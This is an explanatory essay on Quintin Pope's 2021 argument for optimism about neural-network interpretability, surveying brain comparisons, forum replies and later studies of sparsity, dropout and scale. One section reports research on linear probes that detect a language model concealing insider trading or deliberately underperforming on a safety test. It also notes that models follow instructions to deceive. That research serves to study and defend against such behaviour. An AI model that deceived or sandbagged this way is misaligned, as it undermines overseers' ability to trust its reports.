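# Quintin Pope's "The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability"

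## What Pope claimed in 2021

Interpretability research studies how trained machine-learning systems work internally. A neural network, the type of system behind most modern artificial intelligence, is an enormous collection of numbers produced by training. Nobody writes its rules by hand, and its makers can see that it does a task well without knowing how. In *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, Quintin Pope (2021) argued that researchers can probably build systems that perform well and are much easier to understand than those of 2021, and that they had put very little effort into trying. He posted the essay on 16 December 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety whose posts also appear on the larger forum LessWrong.

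At the time, Pope worked in Oregon State University's School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. Two months before the essay, *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (Pope and Fern, 2021) described a way to explain text classifiers. Software searches for the smallest set of word changes that flips the classification of, for example, a film review, and the changed words indicate what the classification depended on. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, later introduced Pope as a PhD student working with Xiaoli Fern and a leading researcher in shard theory, an approach to AI safety that looks for similarities between how AI systems are trained and how people learn over a lifetime. The 2021 essay already relies on a comparison of this kind. It was Pope's first post on the forum, apart from a link to someone else's paper thirteen days earlier.

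Pope considered a system more interpretable the more easily people can either understand, in the abstract, the algorithms it runs or change its internal states to alter its behaviour in useful and predictable ways. Understanding and control often go together, but an engineer may know which setting to change without knowing why the change works, and a researcher may locate a concept inside a network without being able to act on it. Pope's definition counts either understanding or control as progress, which matters for his main evidence because much of what neuroscientists had achieved with brains was control.

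Pope's thesis is about systems that people could build. He was also hopeful that people can understand existing networks, but that is a separate question, and less depends on it.

### Some basic terms

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds the results and outputs a single number. In many networks, that number is zero whenever the sum is negative. The easiest examples come from networks that classify photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described many neurons from one such network, InceptionV1, including a family that detects curves, with each neuron tuned to a different angle.

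A neuron's activation is the number it outputs on a given input. A curve neuron has a high activation when the picture contains a curve at the angle the neuron is tuned to. If someone slowly rotates the picture, that activation falls, and the activation of the neuron tuned to the next angle rises.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues called these neurons polysemantic. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the researchers found no hidden resemblance that would explain the mixture. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to follow because the ambiguity multiplies. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single connection between them represents 25 possible relations.

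A circuit is a small set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable task. In InceptionV1, for example, detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. The circuit consists of those detectors and the weights that connect them.

Superposition is the storage of more concepts than a network has neurons, using directions that overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to store five concepts in two numbers. When all five concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 90 per cent of the inputs, the network kept all five, giving each its own direction in a plane, arranged as a pentagon. Because these directions overlap, a concept that is present also produces a weak false signal for its neighbours. But rare concepts seldom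 occur together, and the network can filter out weak signals. Larger networks have far more room for superposition, because a layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, while the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

Olah and colleagues had used the word "superposition" in 2020, as a conjecture about why polysemantic neurons form. Elhage and colleagues worked out the theory and gave the first clear demonstration in September 2022, nine months after Pope's essay. Pope had part of the idea. He wrote that a network short of neurons has to squeeze different concepts into the same ones. But he did not discuss how rarely each concept occurs, which determines whether sharing neurons helps in the small networks Elhage and colleagues studied. They thought it very unclear how much of their result would carry over to real networks.

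### The belief he was answering

Pope was writing against the common opinion that deep networks (those with many layers) are opaque by nature. A month earlier, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) had opened *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* by reporting a common belief that machine-learning systems learn representations with little in common with human understanding. Among specialists, Olah and colleagues knew some who took meaningful neurons almost for granted and others who thought that networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns people cannot perceive, and that apparent "eye detectors" and the like were misreadings. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article on the neurons described above, described the dispute as very important, because if every neuron were meaningful there would be a path to reverse engineering a whole network.

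Pope called the pessimistic belief false, or at least exaggerated. He also thought it was harmful because it gave people who built new models an excuse not to interpret them and discouraged others from studying existing models. If he was right, the belief partly sustained itself, since researchers who do not try to interpret models will have few results, and the lack of results will seem to support the pessimists. The attitude has persisted. In August 2025, Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people in the field were accustomed to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

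### What researchers had already found

Pope answered the pessimists by citing work on several kinds of network, including OpenAI's circuits research, which he assumed many of his readers knew. In the best result from that research, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors out of simpler detectors for lines and edges. To test their explanation, they wrote a new set of weights by hand, using only the algorithm they believed they had found. The artificial neurons responded much like the natural ones to synthetic curves of many sizes and angles. Few explanations in the field had passed such a demanding test, and this one is a clear case of understanding in Pope's first sense. But it covered only one family of neurons in one image network, and Olah and colleagues, who had spent thousands of hours on such neurons,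 said in 2020 that they had only scratched the surface of that network.

Researchers had so far found human concepts in image and language networks, but people had supplied the data for those networks, and often the categories, so the concepts might have come from them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, allowed a different kind of test because it learns chess by playing against itself and never sees a human game. McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 recorded games and computed the value of many human concepts for each position, such as king safety or whether one side threatens mate. Some of these concepts came from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the team wrote another 116. They then trained probes, simple models meant to predict a concept's value from a network's activations, at every layer of AlphaZero and at many points in its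 training.

Many of the probes worked. For many concepts, accuracy began to climb at about 32,000 training steps out of a million, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing quickly. From 64,000 steps on, a probe at the tenth of twenty layers could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75 (1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). The team also examined the positions where the probe was most wrong, and the errors made some sense. In all twelve of those positions where it rated White's chances too highly, White could capture Black's queen.

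Pope summarised the study as having identified where chess concepts reside in the network and when it discovers them, which slightly overstates the evidence. McGrath and colleagues measured correlation, and a probe can succeed because the network tracks something that tends to accompany the human concept. A successful probe also doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept when it chooses a move. Several concepts, many of them related to pawns, barely showed up. This line of work continued with *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human chess and tested whether four leading grandmasters could grasp and apply them.

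For language models Pope turned to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, alternate between attention layers, which pass information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately and hold about two-thirds of the network's weights. Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

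FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, K and V are tables of weights, and f is a simple function that, in the model they studied, turns negative numbers into zero. Geva and colleagues read this as a memory. Each row of K is a "key" that the layer compares with the input. The closer the match, the more the layer adds of the corresponding row of V, the "value", which pushes the model towards certain next words. (Pope described the outputs of attention as the keys. They are in fact part of what goes into x, and the keys are fixed weights.)

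To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model. For each key, they collected the 25 text fragments that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to fragments that break off in the middle of a time range, such as "from 11:00 am to", and another to text about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a shared last word, while those in higher layers responded to topics.

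The values were harder to read. In the upper layers, the word that a value favoured most was the actual next word of its key's strongest fragment in at most 3.5 per cent of cases, though that is thousands of times better than chance. The students also found 3.6 patterns per key on average, which suggests that many keys are polysemantic. A layer adds up hundreds of memories at once, and in at least 68 per cent of examples its overall prediction differed from that of every single memory in it, so a list of what each memory stores is far from enough to explain what the layer does. Even so, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found only a small gap in interpretability between the memories and sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split a model's activations into separate concepts.

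None of these results involved deliberately changing a model's behaviour, which is half of Pope's definition. For that, he relied on another study, in which researchers suppressed and edited single facts in a language model. He also based his proposals for measuring interpretability on that study.

### The argument

Pope did not number his steps, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Brains perform very well, and evolution made no effort to make them easy to understand.
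2. Neuroscientists have nonetheless learned to read and influence brains to a surprising degree, with crude tools and under conditions much worse than those that machine-learning researchers enjoy.
3. High-performing designs that are also quite interpretable therefore exist, and they are probably not hard to find, since evolution arrived at one without looking for it.
4. Machine-learning researchers have made almost no effort to design interpretable networks, and they have still learned a good deal about the opaque ones they have.
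5. Neglected areas of research often yield large gains once people work on them.
6. People who aim at interpretability should do better than evolution, which did not.
7. So researchers can probably build systems that perform well and are much more interpretable than those of 2021, and the attempt deserves far more effort than it was getting.

Pope's argument depends mostly on the comparison with brains. The findings about image models, AlphaZero and transformers are evidence against the idea that networks are inherently opaque, but they don't establish that anyone can make a network easier to understand without making it worse at its task. Pope expected the loss in performance to be small, and he proposed experiments to test this.

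One objection to the appeal to neglect is that people may avoid a subject because it is hard. Pope's complaint about the pessimists answers this, because if researchers stayed away due to a mistaken belief, their absence is little evidence of the problem's difficulty. The step from evolution to engineers also requires that interpretability improve when designers aim for it. Pope himself saw a danger that a network trained to score well on a measure of interpretability might learn to satisfy the measure without becoming easier to understand.

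### Reception

The forum's listing gives the essay 66 points and 16 comments. LessWrong later held a vote on the posts of 2021, in which 238 people took part. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, users nominated 452 posts, and the 149 that received at least one review went into the final ranking. Pope's essay came 122nd (it is numbered 121 because the list starts at zero). One reader, who had spent a few months in late 2021 and early 2022 weighing up different approaches to making AI safe, commented that Pope's comparison with the neuroscience of the 1960s had done more than anything else they came across in that time to convince them of the potential of interpretability research.

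## The argument from the brain and the replies to it

### The alien machines

Pope began his essay with a puzzle. An alien gives humanity a collection of AI agents, the weakest about as capable as a rat and the strongest as capable as a person. They run on something like neural networks, and the alien made no effort to make them interpretable. A community of researchers has a few decades to study them, under these restrictions:

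- Signals run forwards, backwards and in loops, so there is no neat order of layers to follow.
- Each agent is unique and learned from its own data, which are no longer available.
- The agents never stop running, and nobody can copy, pause or rerun them.
- To see inside an agent, researchers must open its hardware and insert electrodes, which may break it. They can use at most ten per agent, and each electrode is so large that it only records or influences an average over many circuits.
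- They have the technology of the 1960s and know nothing of later machine learning or statistics.

Pope asked readers to predict whether anyone would find the places that carry the agents' reward signal, and whether those places would be much the same in different agents. He also asked whether a current through them would make an agent perceive more reward, and whether moving the electrode would change how the agent sought reward, and how intensely. The agents stand for animals, and researchers have done all of this in animals, though it seems very unlikely judging by the results of machine-learning interpretability. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats find a current through certain brain regions rewarding, and in 1963 Robert Heath showed similar results in humans. According to Pope, the technique has worked in every vertebrate tested so far.

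Pope also cited later work in which researchers had reversibly switched off conditioned fear responses in mice, cured some cases of treatment-resistant depression by stimulating selected neurons, and reconstructed images from brain activity, though poorly. Lie detection interested him most, because a similar method might expose deception by an AI system. Some laboratory studies claimed accuracies as high as 90 per cent, which he did not really believe. Lower estimates were about 75 per cent, and a study of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity, reported 82. He had expected such methods to be useless, so anything over 60 per cent would have surprised him. But he knew that many studies support the polygraph, which he considered worthless, and he asked readers who knew the field to point out flaws.

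Pope suggested four explanations for why brain research seemed to have got further than research on artificial networks. One was that a large network has enough neurons to represent its concepts separately, so larger networks may be easier to interpret.

Another was that the brain is more interpretable than an artificial network of the same size, for which he suggested several causes. Dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of neurons at each step, favours spreading each concept across several neurons. If the share is 10 per cent, a concept stored in one neuron is lost 10 per cent of the time, but a concept that any one of three neurons can carry is lost only when all three are off, or 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent of the time. Brains also have much sparser wiring. A neuron with only a few inputs needs each of them to carry a clean signal, such as "tree", while a densely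 connected neuron can piece the signal together from many sources. Long or widespread computations in the brain use more energy, which favours keeping them local, and brain regions specialise to some extent. Biological neurons are also more sophisticated than artificial ones, so a single one may be able to represent a more complex concept.

Pope's other two explanations don't depend on how brains are built. One is that publication bias, cherry-picking and overselling may make the results look more impressive than they are. He thought this was probably part of the answer. The other is that more total effort has gone into neuroscience, from people less inclined to give up in advance.

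Which explanation is right matters for Pope's thesis. If size or wiring accounts for the gap, engineers can try to copy the brain's advantages. If effort accounts for it, the remedy is to work harder on existing networks rather than design new ones. If the brain results are overstated, there may be no gap to explain.

### What the brain experiments showed

A rat with an electrode in the right part of its brain will press a lever for 24 hours without stopping to eat or drink. This proves that the current drives the rat's behaviour, but not that the rat enjoys it. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting, the drive to get something, from liking, the pleasure of having it, and one can occur without the other. In 1991 Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that a current which made rats eat more did not make them show more signs of enjoying the taste. Pope's example still shows control, since the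 electrodes changed behaviour in a repeatable way. It is a weaker example of understanding, because researchers could find the site and use it for decades without knowing quite what the current was doing.

The evidence on lie detection is weaker. Most recent work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a second or two. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen (2013), in *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, reported that independent researchers acknowledged in nearly every article that the method was not ready for criminal courts. Farah (2014) concluded that no lie detection method of any kind had been proven highly accurate. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* points out that the accuracy figures of 90 per cent and above come from controlled studies with willing and fairly relaxed subjects.

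*Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* (Opancina, Sebek and Janjic, 2024) describes an experiment with a slightly more realistic task. Some volunteers committed a mock crime, stealing CDs, and others did not. All of them also took either a ring or a watch and then denied in the scanner that they had taken anything. The researchers detected the lie about the ring or watch in 69 per cent of participants. For the mock crime, they identified everyone who had committed it but cleared only 33 per cent of those who had not. The average of those two rates is about 67 per cent, a little above the level that would have surprised Pope. The test would still be of little use in practice, because if ten suspects out of a hundred were guilty, it would flag all ten and about sixty innocent people as well.

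Detecting real lies is harder still. In most experiments the researcher tells the subject to lie, so the subject neither chooses to deceive nor stands to gain from it. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* treats this difference between instructed and natural lies as the main weakness of the literature. Opancina and colleagues report that many offenders with psychopathy did not show the expected response in the front of the brain when instructed to deceive. A subject can also spoil a scan by moving a few millimetres.

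The EEG evidence is somewhat more encouraging. In *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022) trained people to use mental tricks against a test for hidden knowledge. One brain signal became less informative, but another still separated people concealing something from people who were not, with an AUC of 0.86. (AUC is the chance that a test scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Pope was therefore right to say that brain recordings carry some information about deception and to distrust the highest figures.

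### The replies

One commenter doubted that brains are a fair guide to trained networks. Brains have a lot of redundancy because they have to survive blows to the head and resist parasites that try to control them, and this redundancy lets people get a result from an electrode placed only roughly in the right area. Training has no such constraints and pushes a network towards compression. The commenter compared such a network to the shortest possible program for a task, which would be nearly impossible to read and would have to be completely redesigned to make any change.

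Pope replied that dropout and other random noise disturb artificial networks during training far more often than knocks disturb a brain. He argued that resistance to parasites should make brains harder to interpret, and that having several easily activated reward centres is a terrible defence against parasites. He also rejected the comparison with the shortest program. Training constantly changes every part of a network, so the parts can only develop together quickly if each can use what the others produce. As evidence, he noted that transformers push towards a particular next word using the same internal code that represents that word as an input. He thought this would be very surprising if networks used the shortest encoding.

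The reply about dropout seems to conflict with the essay, where Pope blamed dropout for making networks harder to interpret. Both claims can be true, since storing a concept in several places helps someone using a crude electrode but hinders someone looking for one neuron per concept. In that case, though, the success of crude tools on brains is weak evidence of how a brain would look to someone with precise tools. The following year, Elhage and colleagues also supported the commenter's point about compression by showing that small networks can pack five concepts into two numbers.

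Another commenter accepted the reward experiments but warned that researchers had found something coarse in the brain that almost matches a human concept but not exactly. Ignoring that mismatch, the commenter argued, would be disastrous for anyone relying on a similar reading of a superhuman AI. The gap between wanting and liking is a good example of such a mismatch. An engineer might mistake something that usually accompanies an AI's concept of human wellbeing for the concept itself, and might not discover the error until the system acted on it.

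Pope answered that he was not proposing to apply the methods of neuroscience to AI. He was arguing that the brain must be much more interpretable than current networks for researchers in the 1960s to have succeeded, so people should be able to build better networks. The commenter largely agreed, and said that most of the reservations were reasons for optimism if the goal was only to make networks as interpretable as people. They disagreed about whether that would be enough. The commenter argued that tests that work on humans could probably pick out the one person in ten who shares your values. If none of the ten does, the same tests will only sometimes help you change them, even with a surgeon who can move single neurons, and the likely result is ten people who are bad in strange new ways. The commenter expected AIs to have either a high or a very low chance of sharing human values, rather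 than a moderate chance that would make such tests useful for sorting them, and expected little opportunity to try again.

The distinction between ersatz and real interpretability came from a commenter who was almost certainly Steven Byrnes, since his later series on brain-like AI uses the same term and repeats a proposal from the comment. The *Brain Inspired* podcast episode *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022) introduces him as a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Ersatz interpretability gives people clues about what a model is doing, for example that it probably sees a curve or expects a high reward. Real interpretability is a full account of what the model is doing, how and why. Byrnes was optimistic that ersatz interpretability would be at least somewhat useful even for superintelligent systems, and he wanted developers to train at least one classifier for every word in the dictionary to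 detect when a model is thinking about it. He was less hopeful about real interpretability because he expected never to grasp some of the concepts the physicist Edward Witten uses to think about string theory, beyond a vague sense of what they relate to, and an advanced AI might have many more such concepts.

Pope saw clues about a model's behaviour and explanations of it as points on one spectrum. Many factors determine a model's behaviour, and a better explanation covers more of them and predicts the behaviour more reliably. He hoped to get far along the spectrum with methods that people considered extreme, such as feeding an AI's activations into a human nervous system so that a person could acquire its concepts directly. Another reader suggested that clues and explanations differed in kind, because clues may work in typical cases and fail in the rare ones that matter most. Pope agreed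 that worst-case reliability was probably the most important part of interpretability, but preferred to give it its own name.

In these terms, all of Pope's examples from neuroscience are ersatz interpretability. Researchers can provoke reward-seeking, block a fear response or guess with better-than-chance accuracy whether someone is lying, but none of this comes close to a full account of what a brain is doing. The examples are evidence that useful clues are easy to find in a complicated system, but they do not address Byrnes's worry about real interpretability.

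A further objection concerned the feedback needed to calibrate a lie detector. With people, a researcher can ask someone in a scanner to tell a few truths and a few lies. The commenter did not know whether similar feedback would be easier or harder to get from an AI, and wondered whether anyone could instruct GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to lie consciously. The reply was that getting a model to lie reliably would at first be orders of magnitude harder than asking a person, but that producing large amounts of data would then be orders of magnitude easier. The prediction about data has held up well, and getting models to lie has become less of an obstacle because later models follow instructions to deceive.

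### Brains and networks side by side

Pope compared brains studied with crude tools to networks studied with good ones. Comparing similar methods gives a different picture.

The nearest equivalent of an electrode is steering, or changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its activations. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet, that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it strongly, the model described itself as the bridge. The effect was at least as specific as anything Olds and Milner achieved, and the researchers could undo it at will and repeat it on an identical copy of the model. But steering, like an electrode, can have side effects that nobody predicted, and the effect of pushing a pattern far beyond its normal range is weak evidence of what the pattern does in ordinary use.

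The nearest equivalent of a brain scan is a probe. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, using examples in which the model had been honest or deceptive. The team tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The probes' AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999, compared with 0.86 for the EEG signal that withstood countermeasures. A probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. By comparison, the fMRI test of the mock crime raised a false alarm on two-thirds of innocent people.

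These numbers come from different tasks, and the probes share some of the weaknesses of lie detection in people. Some of their training examples were lies told on instruction, and the model had not learned to evade the probes the way a person may learn to fool a scanner. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance too weak for a robust defence, and the model was far less capable than the leading ones of late 2026. According to *The Story So Far*, more elaborate tools that map a model's concepts in detail generally failed to beat simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection.

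Even so, it is hard to argue that brains are easier to read than neural networks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the goal of interpretability as a highly precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, which is much more than any real scanner provides. Researchers can already record every activation in a network, rerun it on new inputs and watch it change during training. This access doesn't show that networks are better organised than brains. A language model studied through ten thick electrodes might well look more opaque than a rat's brain. Pope's claim is about organisation, and nobody has compared brains and networks with equal tools.

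Another reason to doubt that the reward experiments reveal much about trained networks comes from Byrnes's account of the brain, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises. In this account, the brain consists of a learning subsystem, which resembles a neural network that starts out random, and a steering subsystem, which contains the innate drives and supplies the reward signals that train the rest. On this view, Olds and Milner found part of the steering subsystem, which genes put in much the same place in every rat. The equivalent in an artificial agent is the reward function, which its programmers write and so don't have to search for. As Byrnes said in his comment, the engineers behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could watch its estimate of whether it was winning during a game.

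Much of the brain's apparent legibility may likewise come from its inherited layout. The substantia nigra, a small region involved in movement and reward, is in the same place and does much the same job across people and even species. Such regions are also very old, and many of the animals that have them are not especially intelligent. If intelligence depends more on flexible tissue such as the cortex, the brain's most interpretable parts may contribute least to the performance that Pope wanted to preserve. This is disputed, because the cortex is less flexible than people often suppose. Genes largely fix its long-range wiring before birth, and people who recover from a stroke do so mostly through small changes near the damage. An engineer could imitate that arrangement by dividing a network into fixed modules with narrow channels between them, which would be a more specific lesson than the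 claim that brains are interpretable.

If brains are not more interpretable than networks, Pope loses his example of a high-performing design that is easier to understand than current ones. That would not affect his appeal to neglect, and the success of probes and steering supports his optimism about existing models. Researchers can only find out whether a different kind of network would be easier to understand by changing the design or the training and measuring the effect.

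## Whether capable networks can be made easier to understand

Pope expected training without dropout, more neurons and sparser connections to make a network easier to understand. He also proposed a measure, suppressability, for checking whether such changes work. Later experiments are relevant to all four ideas.

### Dropout

Pope's ideal network has one neuron per layer for each human concept, such as trees or rocks. Dropout penalises that arrangement, and the penalty grows with depth. At the 10 per cent dropout rate in Pope's example, a concept held by a single neuron in each layer has a 28 per cent chance (0.9¹²) of getting through 12 layers. With three copies in every layer, the chance is almost 99 per cent.

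Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treated the same problem with the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. Let C be the amount of information a layer can carry without dropout, D the share of neurons switched off and N the number of layers. A network without redundancy can then carry roughly

C(1 − D)^N

from one end to the other, and a network with well-designed redundancy can carry roughly

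C(1 − D).

For D = 0.1 and N = 12, these are 0.28C and 0.9C. The second is far higher than copying could achieve, since storing three copies of each concept leaves room for only a third as many. An efficient code spreads each concept over many neurons, in combinations that let later layers recover what is missing. Pope was therefore right that dropout discourages having one neuron per concept, and the best defence against dropout is even further from his ideal than three copies.

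It is less clear that dropout makes a whole layer harder to read. Marshall and Kirchner found that, with more dropout, simple summaries of a layer's activity captured more of the input. At a dropout rate of 20 per cent, one statistic of the network's activity was close to its value in the visual cortex of mice and macaques. By that statistic, dropout makes networks more like brains, although Pope had cited it as a reason they are harder to read than brains.

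Dropout also affects how much a network stores. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on small logic problems and estimated how many neurons each would need to hold its concepts without overlap. As dropout rose, that number fell by up to half, and accuracy fell too. They tentatively suggest that redundant storage takes up room, so the network loses its less important concepts. If so, dropout leaves fewer concepts to explain but makes each one harder to find in a single neuron. The effect was weaker in the larger networks, and they called the analysis preliminary.

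Dropout can't be the main obstacle to understanding networks, because the tiny networks that Elhage and colleagues trained without it still stored overlapping concepts. Dropout is also easy to remove. Pope cited *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, which recovered its benefits by adding a term to the training objective and some noise to the updates. Google used no dropout in the main phase of training PaLM, a 2022 large language model.

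### Size

Pope argued that a network with more neurons has less need to squeeze several concepts into each. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine image networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights, trained on one million to 400 million images. For each of 767 units, people saw images that activated the unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images would activate it more.

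The experiment collected more than 130,000 answers. With real photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and the newest designs did slightly worse. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network in which Olah and colleagues found curve detectors. Scores fell sharply when the new images were less extreme examples, so even the 80 per cent figure overstates how well people understood the networks.

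A likely reason is that a larger network also learns more concepts, so it may be as short of neurons as a smaller one. The experiment covered only image networks, all far smaller than today's language models. Research on language models suggests that extra neurons do help if each has few connections.

### Sparse wiring

Pope suggested using a training objective that penalises connections, so that each neuron would have few inputs and need a clean signal from each. An early test was brain-inspired modular training, which Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced in 2023. It gives each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections. On small tasks, such as computing a formula, the trained networks separated into modules that are visible in a diagram.

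Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every table to zero, gradually raising the share of zeros during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

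The team then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they ran a search procedure to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else in the model ablated, meaning fixed at its average value. The nodes of these circuits are single neurons and the channels through which layers exchange numbers, and the edges are the nonzero weights between them.

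In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. An early feed-forward layer computes two signals from the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

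On average across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than equally good circuits in a dense model of similar ability. Removing a circuit's few nodes also badly damaged the full model's performance, which suggests that the model uses them.

A circuit that tracks whether one list is inside another provided a more demanding test. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. The complete model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is understanding in Pope's sense, since the researchers used their explanation to predict a mistake that nobody had been looking for. However, each circuit took about a day of a researcher's work, and the team analysed only three tasks by hand, chosen because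 their circuits looked simple.

Larger models were easier to interpret, as Pope had hoped, when the team kept the number of nonzero weights the same. They were also more capable. Each neuron then has fewer connections, so adding neurons doesn't simply make the network more tangled. But the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still described that limit as a challenge.

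The circuits may not accurately reflect how the model works. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on simple English stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The circuit for the corresponding sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

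In another task, the model had to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". All the examples used in the search had one male and one female name, and the search often returned a circuit that picked the opposite sex to the second name. The full model can't have been relying on that shortcut, because it got 81 per cent of sentences right when both names were the same sex. Drori blamed the search procedure rather than sparse training. Drori's version also set the removed parts to zero instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful, so the criticism may not fully apply to the original results.

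In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the problem by testing single weights across ordinary text instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To pass, a rule could apply to at most half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25 per cent. The rule also had to work reliably on ten samples of new text.

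| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share about sixfold between them. The absolute figures are less certain because they cover only feed-forward layers and depend on which language model writes the rules, although the ranking stayed the same with four different ones. The rules can refer only to nearby words, so some weights may have a simple role that no such rule can express. Even a successful rule shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. At least by this test, most of the nonzero weights in the best model remain unexplained.

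Sparsity does not always help, either. In an experiment on vision models, pruning produced circuits with about 2.5 times fewer edges, but individual neurons became no more selective and the concepts extracted from the models were no easier to interpret. Pruning seemed to move the computation around rather than separate it into simpler parts. Dense language models may also be easier to understand than the scores for their individual weights suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with ordinary feed-forward neurons as with sparse autoencoders. If that holds widely, part of the problem is the choice of tools, and a new kind of network is less necessary than Pope thought.

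### Suppressability

To compare designs, researchers need a measure of interpretability. Pope took his from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, who looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, a language model from Google that fills in missing words. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, they gave BERT several differently worded sentences with "Dublin" left out. For each neuron w in the feed-forward layers, with normal activation w̄, they computed the score

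Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

where P is the probability that BERT gives to the correct answer. The formula raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect on P along the way. For a single neuron, the total equals the probability that BERT would lose if that neuron were off. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly for most wordings of a fact, which left about four per fact.

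Setting those neurons' activations to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. Setting activations to zero in neurons chosen just for being highly active reduced the probability by only 1.5 per cent.

Pope proposed to average this effect over many facts. If p is the probability of the right answer before suppression and p′ the probability afterwards, suppressability is the average of

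(p − p′) / p

which is 0.29 for BERT. Researchers could retrain a model with different architectures and settings and see which versions scored higher. They could even train for a high score directly, because the method that finds the neurons relies on gradients, the same quantities that training uses to adjust weights. Pope hoped that this would make a network concentrate each piece of knowledge in the neurons most responsible for it.

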